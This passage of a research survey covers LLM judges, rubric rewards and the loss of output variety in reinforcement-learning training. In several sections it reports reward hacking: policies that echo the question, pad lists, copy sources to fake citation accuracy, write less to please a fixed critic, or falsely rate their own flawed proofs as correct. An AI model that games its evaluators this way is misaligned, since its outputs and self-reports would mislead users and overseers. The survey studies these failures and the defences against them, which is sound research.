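Two biases explain part of the models' failure. Some models changed their probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the proposals. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question they were written in response to, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

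The human standard has weaknesses too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which may be too little to form a considered opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, uses conference reviewers' soundness scores as its standard. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from the submissions those reviewers scored. Reviewers spend more than ten minutes on a paper, but they also see its results, which a judge given only the proposal does not.

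### Whether imperfect agreement sets a ceiling

A judge that agrees with people 60% or 73% of the time may look as though it could never train a policy to satisfy them fully. But an agreement rate combines the judge's errors with the disagreements among people, and a simple model can separate the two. Suppose most experts would prefer a particular one of two texts, and each individual expert picks that text with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

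agreement between experts = q² + (1 − q)²

If a judge picks the majority's choice with probability a, it agrees with any one expert with probability

agreement between judge and expert = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

On TASTE's 92 pairs, experts agree 77% of the time, which makes q about 0.87. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would therefore score 87%, ten points above the estimated human score. Fable 5's score of 60% corresponds to a value of about 0.64 for a, so human disagreement explains little of its shortfall on these pairs. On the unfiltered proposals, experts agree only 53% of the time, so q is 0.62 and even a perfect judge would agree with an individual researcher only 62% of the time. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that all experts are equally reliable and err independently.

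Even if a is 0.64, that does not by itself limit how far training can improve the policy, because random errors mostly slow training, whereas errors the judge makes repeatedly can stop it. Showing the judge both orders largely cancels order effects. But if the judge prefers proposals that echo the question, repeating the comparison would not remove that preference, and a policy trained on its judgements would probably learn to echo the question.

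In Goel and colleagues' study, the three frontier judges were far stricter than the experts. When experts marked a criterion as met, the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time, yet they agreed with the experts that the trained policy met more criteria than the original. Strictness that applies equally to every answer does no harm in GRPO. But the training judge's failure to account for cost affected some plans more than others, so the trained policy produced plans that the experts found harder to carry out.

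Human judgments can also be improved on. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and categorised why they disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A judge that read carefully and knew the literature could be right in such cases when a human rater was wrong, and the benchmark would sometimes mark its answer wrong.

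Another 21% of disagreements came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. No judge can agree with both sides in these cases, so training a policy on a single score means favouring somebody's priorities. The largest identified group, at 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Running the proposed experiments could settle many of these disagreements, but neither the researchers' votes nor a better LLM judge can.

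## Measurements of novelty and variety after training

Scoring outputs one at a time cannot reveal a loss of variety (*Evaluation Blindness*, 2026), because each answer can be good even when all of them are alike. For example, an expert who compares two research plans can say which is better, but not whether the model would write much the same plan every time. To find out whether training enables a model to produce new kinds of output or narrows it to a few that the judge likes, researchers have to sample many answers to the same prompt and compare them.

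### Measures of variety

For problems with known answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 15.5%, and its average pass@256 is 96%, because 256 attempts almost always solve the first problem and have a 92% chance of solving the second. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

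Stories and advice have no correct answer, so researchers count different answers. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) samples ten answers to a prompt and counts how many are distinct. Two answers are distinct if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new names does not count as distinct. A small model trained on 1,000 human-labelled pairs classifies the answers. The paper gives the model's accuracy on test pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another, so the counts are approximate.

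Another method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures the similarity of two texts by the angle between their embeddings. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. Researchers can use these scores to calculate the effective number of different answers in a set. For 16 samples, this number ranges from 1 if they all match to 16 if they have nothing in common.

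### Many attempts at problems with known answers

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities began with verifiable rewards, where pass@k gives a clean measurement. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

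The decline grew during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Six update rules gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, and making the trained model's sampling more random did not close the gap.

A model with hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems each model could solve. The starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one to 23 of its 25. Programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, showed the same pattern.

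By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning selects among those it already has. An LLM judge that only returns scores would have the same limitation as an exact check, since it can favour a good answer but doesn't show the policy how to write one.

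### Evidence for new solutions

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result, that prolonged training led to new solutions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes this position as the view that new solutions depend on unfamiliar kinds of task and enough training time.

Longer training sometimes helps after progress seems to have stopped. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short runs mostly taught small models to format their answers correctly, but a further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The models may already have been able to solve the extra problems before training. The same paper examined 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning, and the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

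*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how pass@k can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the success rate is probably around one in eight, and at that rate 256 attempts would almost always include a correct answer. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate the model's probability on a few solutions.

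In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model was trained on the same mathematics problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but more problems went from solved to unsolved. Chance can produce some of this movement, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

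In a second, more persuasive experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. Standard GRPO learns nothing from such problems, so they penalised each wrong answer by a fixed amount. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on the harder benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks it roughly matched the starting model, while standard GRPO fell below the starting model on all four.

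Tasks with several dependent steps may allow more new solutions. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions required two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the starting model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, including five that the starting model had missed, but failed one that the starting model had solved. On questions with two independent searches, there were also five gains and one loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, a combined split of 10–2 or better would occur about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real but small. Training the model to imitate worked examples of the same training questions lowered the score on linked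 searches to 73, whereas Yue and colleagues found the reverse effect for imitation in mathematics.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time. It completes the task about once in 3,125 attempts, so 256 attempts would usually all fail. If training raises each step to 80%, the model completes the task 33% of the time, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

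The 2026 results suggest that standard training usually narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but that the narrowing depends partly on the training problems and isn't a fixed limit. Most of these experiments used models with about seven billion parameters, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as open in October.

### Sameness in stories and other open-ended answers

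*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models give similar answers to open-ended requests. The study used 100 requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

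Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt had a similarity score above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed that threshold two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity, but neither study collected human answers for comparison.

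Schaeffer and colleagues also challenge the original paper's main example, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the original data, 90% of the answers used a river and only 3% used weaving, so one image dominated rather than two. Newer models still used a river in 80.5% of answers, alongside many rarer images. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

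In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) counted words instead of using embeddings. They collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using five slightly different wordings of a request for a story. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and 51.2% mentioned a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. These words were about as rare in amateur stories on Reddit as in the novels, so the models weren't copying a common human habit. The finding applies most clearly to requests that give no guidance, although Hamilton and Mimno noticed similar behaviour with more detailed ones.

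A model can often give more varied answers than it does by default. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, and 16 of them averaged fewer than four distinct answers in ten. But when three of the strongest models were shown their earlier answers and asked for a different one each time, they roughly matched the variety of eight people. The eight were the paper's own authors, who probably vary less than the general public. A narrow set of default answers therefore doesn't show that a model can no longer give others.

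### Which stage of training removes variety

Comparing finished models can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the sameness. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety after each stage of training for Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model with public training data. The study sampled 16 answers per prompt across 15 kinds of task. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the starting model's variety, measured with embeddings.

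| Version | Imitating examples | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before reinforcement learning began. The Think version lost the most variety while learning to imitate two other models' reasoning, and turning its reasoning off did not restore it. Some loss is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, 38% of the loss remained on one programming benchmark and 83% on a test of following instructions.

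For stories, the effective number of different answers fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both full versions, but an LLM judge still preferred their stories to the starting model's more than 97% of the time. The version trained only by reinforcement learning kept its variety but won about half of its comparisons, because its reward had nothing to do with fiction.

In the Think version's stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model had learned to tell similar stories in different words, so measuring only the wording would have been misleading.

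The reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards, so these figures don't show how an LLM judge would affect variety. The closest evidence is from preference tuning. The Instruct version's data for that stage included pairs judged by a GPT model, and the stage removed 23% of the original variety, compared with 4% for Think. But Think had little variety left to lose by then, so the judged pairs may not explain the difference. Hamilton and Mimno also found their 11 words in 3.0% of the Olmo 3 training stories used for imitation, 8.0% of those used for preference tuning and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The later stages may therefore have favoured such stories, but Hamilton and Mimno did not establish the cause.

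### How a fixed taste leads to convergence

A judge's slight preference can make a policy repetitive. Suppose a model writes four kinds of story equally often and readers like them equally, but the judge gives lighthouse stories 7.2 and the other kinds 7.0. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, the optimal policy is exp(0.2 / 0.05), or about 55, times as likely to write a lighthouse story as each other kind. The share of lighthouse stories rises from 25% to 95%. The judge's average score rises by only 0.14 points, and readers like the stories no more than before.

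A judge that scores each story separately does not correct the loss of variety, and GRPO magnifies small preferences by dividing by the spread of scores. Changing the update rule may not be enough to prevent convergence, though. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that the loss of variety in reinforcement learning has a more basic cause than any particular algorithm.

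Jiang and colleagues tested whether LLM judges and reward models give equally good answers equal scores. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with the models' scores. The two correlated less for answers of similar quality and for answers that people disagreed about. Part of this drop is statistical, because any judge's scores correlate less with human ratings when the ratings hardly vary. Even so, when a judge gives different scores to equally good answers, training amplifies that preference.

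In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B for quality alone, using GRPO on 10,000 real requests to chatbots and a learned reward model to score the answers. On NoveltyBench, the average number of distinct answers in a set of ten fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The reward model was not a prompted LLM judge, and few studies have measured diversity before and after training with such judges. But the mechanism is the same for any scorer that rates each answer separately and consistently gives certain kinds of answer higher scores.

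### Rewarding difference as well as quality

Li, Zhang and colleagues then changed the reward so that repetition lowered it. Their method, DARLING, uses a classifier to decide which answers to a prompt mean the same thing:

reward = quality score × share of the other answers that differ in meaning

Suppose a model writes four jokes. Two use the same pun and score 8 each, and the other two, which differ from the pun and from each other, score 7 and 5. Each joke's score is multiplied by the fraction of the other jokes it differs from. Each version of the pun differs from two of the other three, so its reward falls to 8 × 2/3, or 5.3. The joke that scored 7 keeps its full reward, which is now the highest in the group. Because the two numbers are multiplied, a joke that scores 0 earns nothing for being unusual.

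The experiments also tested a reward for difference that took less compute, which counted the four-word sequences in an answer that appeared in no other answer. GPT-4o judged the creative-writing comparisons in this table.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Distinct answers in ten | Varied word sequences | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 93.9% | 7.1% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 61.1% |
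| Quality × different wording | 3.59 | 95.6% | 71.9% |
| Quality × different meaning (DARLING) | 5.49 | 96.0% | 68.8% |

Quality and variety did not trade off as they usually do, at least by these measures. Both rewards for difference led to a higher win rate than rewarding quality alone. But GPT-4o's preferences did not show which reward preserved different ideas and which mostly varied the wording. The word-sequence measure also barely changed under quality-only training, even though more than half of the distinct answers disappeared.

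DARLING's success also depended on removing GRPO's division by the spread of scores. This raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49 when training included the reward for different meaning, but only from 2.08 to 2.28 when training rewarded quality alone.

In mathematics, rewarding differences in meaning also increased the range of problems a model could solve. For a four-billion-parameter model, average pass@128 on four competitions was 50.2% before training, 53.4% after training on correctness alone and 61.0% with DARLING. This is further evidence that reinforcement learning does not have to lower pass@k. When differences in wording were rewarded instead, the policy switched into other languages or added remarks about the problem's difficulty, which made its word sequences unusual without offering another solution. Its pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for training on correctness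 alone.

A reward for different meaning can also produce novelty that doesn't help the user. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each followed by a long explanation. The different shops are useful, but the user had asked for no explanation. Li and colleagues count the second Bellroy answer as meaningfully different because it gives other reasons.

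*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) takes a related approach to fiction, first training a model on additional creative writing and then using reinforcement learning with a reward for variety across a group of stories. The initial training may matter because the reward can only select among stories that the model generates.

### Variety and creativity

All these counts compare a model's answers with one another, so ten different clichéd plots count as ten distinct stories. Hamilton and Mimno's comparison with published novels comes closer to measuring originality, but a policy could pass it with a superficial change, such as replacing every lighthouse with a windmill.

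DARLING mainly prevented the eight-billion-parameter model from losing variety rather than increasing it. The model gave 5.49 distinct answers after training, compared with 5.28 before. The 70-billion-parameter model's count rose from 2.95 to 4.26, but ten samples are too few to show whether the additional answers were new to the model or ones it had previously given only rarely. Finding out would require sampling the starting model hundreds of times, as researchers do for pass@k.

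The reward and the test may also share mistakes, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels that Zhang and colleagues used for NoveltyBench's. A policy that learned to exploit those mistakes would score well on both without producing more ideas.

High variety can also be a sign of a weak model. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers of the 20 models on NoveltyBench, 6.74 in ten, while the 405-billion-parameter model gave 3.20. When Zhang and colleagues combined variety with a reward model's rating of quality, the small model scored 2.81 out of 10 and the large one 3.39. They also note that consistency is sometimes better, as in medical advice. Eight people asked to recommend a car will name several different cars between them, but each would probably give the same answer if asked again. Whether a model should behave like one of those people or like all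 eight depends on what its users want, which a count of distinct answers doesn't measure.

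## Experiments in which the judge changes along with the model

In most of the experiments described so far, the judge and its criteria stay the same while the policy changes. If a fixed judge limits how far a policy can improve, a judge that improves during training might raise that limit. Researchers have tried revising rubrics, retraining judges and replacing scores with written advice. They usually report better results than with a fixed judge, but almost all of their systems also use information from outside the training loop, such as expert grades, retrieved documents or a stronger model's judgements.

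### How judges go out of date

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges trained on older models' answers can still assess newer models' answers. They used mathematics problems with known solutions. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. They trained three judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three methods for each.

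All nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy on those answers every time, by up to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine retrained judges were more accurate on newer answers than on older ones, so the newer answers were not simply harder to judge. Updating old judges with further training on newer answers also worked, and with one of the methods it reduced the loss in accuracy from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

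In 17 of 18 tests, judges were also less accurate on questions that were not in their training, by up to 10.2 points, even though the answers came from the same models. A judge trained for one set of prompts may therefore become less reliable when developers try to extend a policy to new ones.

These losses in accuracy are modest, but the newer models had not been trained against the judges. A policy trained against a judge also learns which answers the judge gets wrong, and the judge can then lose accuracy much faster, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

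### Rubrics revised during training

A rubric written in advance can't cover everything a policy will produce. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards answers for mentioning that limewater turns milky. If one answer also says that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility, both answers get the same score.

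The method adds criteria to the rubric at every training step. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version in each pair. It lists differences that the existing rubric misses and turns them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones. Many of them concern evidence, practicality or attempts to game the rubric, such as listing too many items.

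Rezaei and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on everyday requests and tested it on two public benchmarks, on which language models compare answers.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| New criteria from comparison with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
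| New criteria from comparison with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The new criteria helped on every measure. But the best policy's gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from 25 points to about two after adjusting for length, so most of the gain came with longer answers. A second policy, trained on science questions, scored 38.1% on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond, compared with 36.2% with human-written rubrics alone, a difference of about four questions out of 198.

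Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. The error in each training update then has a limit:

size of the error ≤ G × total weight of the missing criteria

G measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its weights. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit only if the criterion is part of what makes an answer good. The formula does not cover plausible criteria that o3-mini invents but no reader cares about.

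*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains an eight-billion-parameter policy to search the web and write long reports with citations, using rubrics that are based on documents and change during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes criteria for each question from search results. During training, it reads the policy's reports and the material the policy found, then adds criteria that reward useful information uncovered by one of the reports and criteria that penalise tricks, such as copying a source word for word to make citations look accurate.

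The system keeps the rubric short by dropping criteria on which all the reports score the same and keeping those whose scores vary most. This suits GRPO, but it may also favour criteria that the judge marks inconsistently, because random errors make scores vary too.

The policy first learned to imitate GPT-5's searches and reports, which brought its average over four benchmarks in health, science and general research to 53.9. Reinforcement learning raised this to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI Deep Research at 64.9. The gains ranged from 6.4 to 16 points across the benchmarks, although some training prompts resembled those in the benchmarks. The policy also did about as well as or better than commercial systems on a new test of determining whether patients with particular genetic variants are eligible for a treatment. All of these tasks call for a researched report, so the results show transfer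 between subjects more than between kinds of work. The gains are also measured against the policy before reinforcement learning, so they include any improvement that training with a fixed rubric would have produced.

### Rubrics attacked before training

Developers can also look for a rubric's weaknesses before a policy can exploit them. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), one model attacks the rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. If a second model confirms that the flaw is serious, a third revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.

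After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for rubrics produced by the refinement method in *Chasing the Tail*. The number of criteria barely changed. Writing out the bad answers was important, because accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker just described possible flaws.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, found a possible reason. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked models which version was better. With rubrics from HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time when it read the rubrics and 91% when it compared answers written to satisfy them. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 15% and 76%. A model that revises a rubric just by reading it may therefore make the rubric worse.

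Training with the repaired rubrics also produced better policies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 chat requests and tested them on other benchmarks. A three-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 15.6% to 18.2% with the original rubrics and to 24.3% with the repaired ones. A stronger four-billion-parameter model gained much less, rising from 40.0% to 41.7% with the original rubrics and to 42.4% with the repaired ones.

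The rubrics' accuracy rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. Yang, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the rubrics had become robust, since fewer attacks succeeded. But the number of successful attacks would also fall if the attacker stopped finding new ones or the model checking for flaws missed them. The researchers acknowledge that this model's mistakes can end up in the rubric. The rubric is also fixed once training starts, so a policy could still exploit a flaw that the attacker missed. This method could be combined with *Rubric Dropout*, which changes the reward during training by ignoring random criteria at each step.

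### A critic that looks for the likeliest flaw

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic reads an answer and picks out one thing that is probably wrong, and an outside check determines whether it is. For a biography, the check compares the claim with Wikipedia, and for a program, it uses a test case that the critic proposes. If the check confirms the flaw, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. In debate training, by contrast, the critic is rewarded for persuading an LLM judge.

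The method relies on a simple equivalence. If each check returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, an answer passes every check exactly when its lowest result is 1:

passes everything = minimum result over all possible checks

A perfect critic would find that minimum with a single check, however many checks were possible. Real critics are less reliable, but Wu and colleagues still needed far fewer checks when they used one. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with a critic to write eight-sentence biographies, and the share of the model's claims that were correct rose from 65.3% to 88.9% with 77,000 checks. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks. The test covered 50 people who were not in the training data, so it shows improvement on new prompts of the same kind.

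An experiment with a four-billion-parameter model shows why the critic has to keep learning:

| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The policy produced a slightly higher share of correct facts with the fixed critic than with the trained critic, but it achieved this by writing less, and its biographies contained fewer correct facts than the untrained model's. With the trained critic, the policy both added correct facts and removed mistakes.

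In programming, the fixed critic's tests became easier to avoid. The share that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the final programs was small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the trained one.

### A judge trained on the policy's own answers

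In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues adapted the judge to the policy before training the policy. They took 16 answers to each problem from the policy, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and had gpt-oss-120b label each answer right or wrong. They used about 19,000 of these examples to train a 32-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. They then used the finished judge to train the policy. The recipe for training the judge is the same as in *J1*, by some of the same researchers.

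On hard-to-check mathematics problems, with no correct answers shown to the judge, the policy averaged 43.4% across five benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for a policy trained with a conventional reward model. It also did better on open-ended requests, with a win rate of 14.7% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, while the other policy's was 8.5%.

Meta's summary of the work, *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, describes two versions of the judge trained on other models' answers, one on answers from a weaker Llama model and the other on answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Both became more accurate on new answers from the model they had trained on, but neither improved the policy. The judge trained on the policy's own answers was a better judge for training than gpt-oss-120b, which had supplied its labels. Familiarity with the policy's mistakes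 may therefore matter as much as general ability.

Meta also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers. This worked no better than using the same model as a judge without the extra training, whereas the larger judge's accuracy rose by ten percentage points. Meta concludes that the judge needs to be much more capable than the policy, but a model this small may be unable to learn to check difficult mathematics.

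### DeepSeekMath-V2

The most impressive results from a judge that improves along with the model it trains are in mathematical proofs. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so grading it requires checking whether each step follows. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do this and used its scores to train another model to write proofs.

They collected 17,503 problems, mostly from competitions, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The judge, which they call the verifier, learned to list a proof's flaws and predict the experts' grade:

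judge's reward = 1 − |predicted grade − expert's grade|

This formula rewards a judge for giving a bad proof the right grade even if the judge invents the flaws it lists. Mathematicians therefore graded the judge's written analyses too, and the researchers trained a second model to check whether the listed flaws were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the judge's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's grades stayed as accurate as before.

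#### Teaching the writer to find its own mistakes

When the proof writer had to assess its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. So the researchers had it follow each proof with a self-assessment and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × proof's grade + 0.24 × accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-assessment

If a proof deserves 0.5, the model receives a total reward of 0.62 for an honest and well-argued self-assessment, but at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. If the proof deserves 0, the model still receives 0.24 for an honest assessment and nothing for claiming perfection. The best strategy is to find and repair the flaws before finishing.

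#### The loop

As the writer improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find. Shao, Luo and colleagues turned the proofs that were hard to judge into new training data for the judge. The judge writes many independent analyses of each proof, and a second model checks those that report a flaw. If enough analyses with the lowest grade pass the check, that grade becomes the proof's label. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. Each new writer starts from the latest judge, and the next judge starts from a model that can both write and judge proofs.

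Repeating the analysis makes the automatic labels better than a single verdict. If one analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a subtle error, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses will detect it (1 − 0.9^64). But if the judge cannot detect a certain kind of error at all, more analyses won't help, and the proof will enter the training data as correct. The researchers checked some automatic labels against experts' judgments and found good agreement.

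#### Contest results

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the proof it rated highest. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on a fifth. Both were gold-medal scores. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

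Experts graded these proofs, so the writer can't have earned its scores by exploiting its own judge. It also reportedly beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the researchers' own 91 problems, but the judge from the final round graded those, so that comparison is weaker evidence. The contest scores also depend on a strong starting model and a lot of test-time compute, so they show what the whole system can do but not how much each improvement to the judge contributed.

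#### Human labels and facts of the matter

Expert grades for the first judge and for the model that checks it were essential at the start to establish what counts as a valid proof. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced the experts entirely, so the loop could run for at least two rounds without new human grades.

This method suits proofs for reasons that may not apply to other kinds of writing. If someone points out that a step divides by zero, any competent reader can confirm it. The second model relies on confirming a flaw being easier than finding one. In an essay, it could confirm that a quotation is wrong, but whether the ending is weak is partly a matter of taste. More checking would not settle differences in taste, just as it would not settle the disagreements over priorities among Baig and colleagues' researchers.

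The rule for labelling good work also depends on the subject. A proof with no flaws is a good proof, so it is reasonable to give full marks when repeated checks find nothing wrong. But a story can have no identifiable flaws and still be dull, so the same loop applied to fiction might teach a policy to write stories that are hard to criticise rather than stories people want to read. The method might work better for the parts of a research plan or a medical answer that are either right or wrong.

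### Written lessons instead of scores

When a judge writes a detailed critique and then returns only a score, most of the critique goes unused. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to use the critique itself in *LLM-as-a-Coach*. In their method, called experiential learning, a "coach" reads an answer and its rubric, then writes general lessons for similar tasks. For a chapter of a travel guide, a lesson might be to support broad claims with concrete sensory details.

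A copy of the starting model, called the teacher, receives the lessons along with the prompt. The policy receives only the prompt. At each word of the policy's answer, training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's:

loss = average over words of KL(policy given the prompt ‖ teacher given the prompt and lessons)

The policy gradually learns to write as it would if given the lessons. Ye and colleagues estimate that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while 1,024 tokens of advice could carry up to 17,600. They stress that this is a theoretical limit and that the usable information may be far smaller.

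The method's baseline was reinforcement learning on rubric scores, with the same 7,500 chat prompts and feedback model. In this table, the starting version of each policy served as that policy's judge or coach. GPT-4o graded the results. Only the first test resembles the training prompts.

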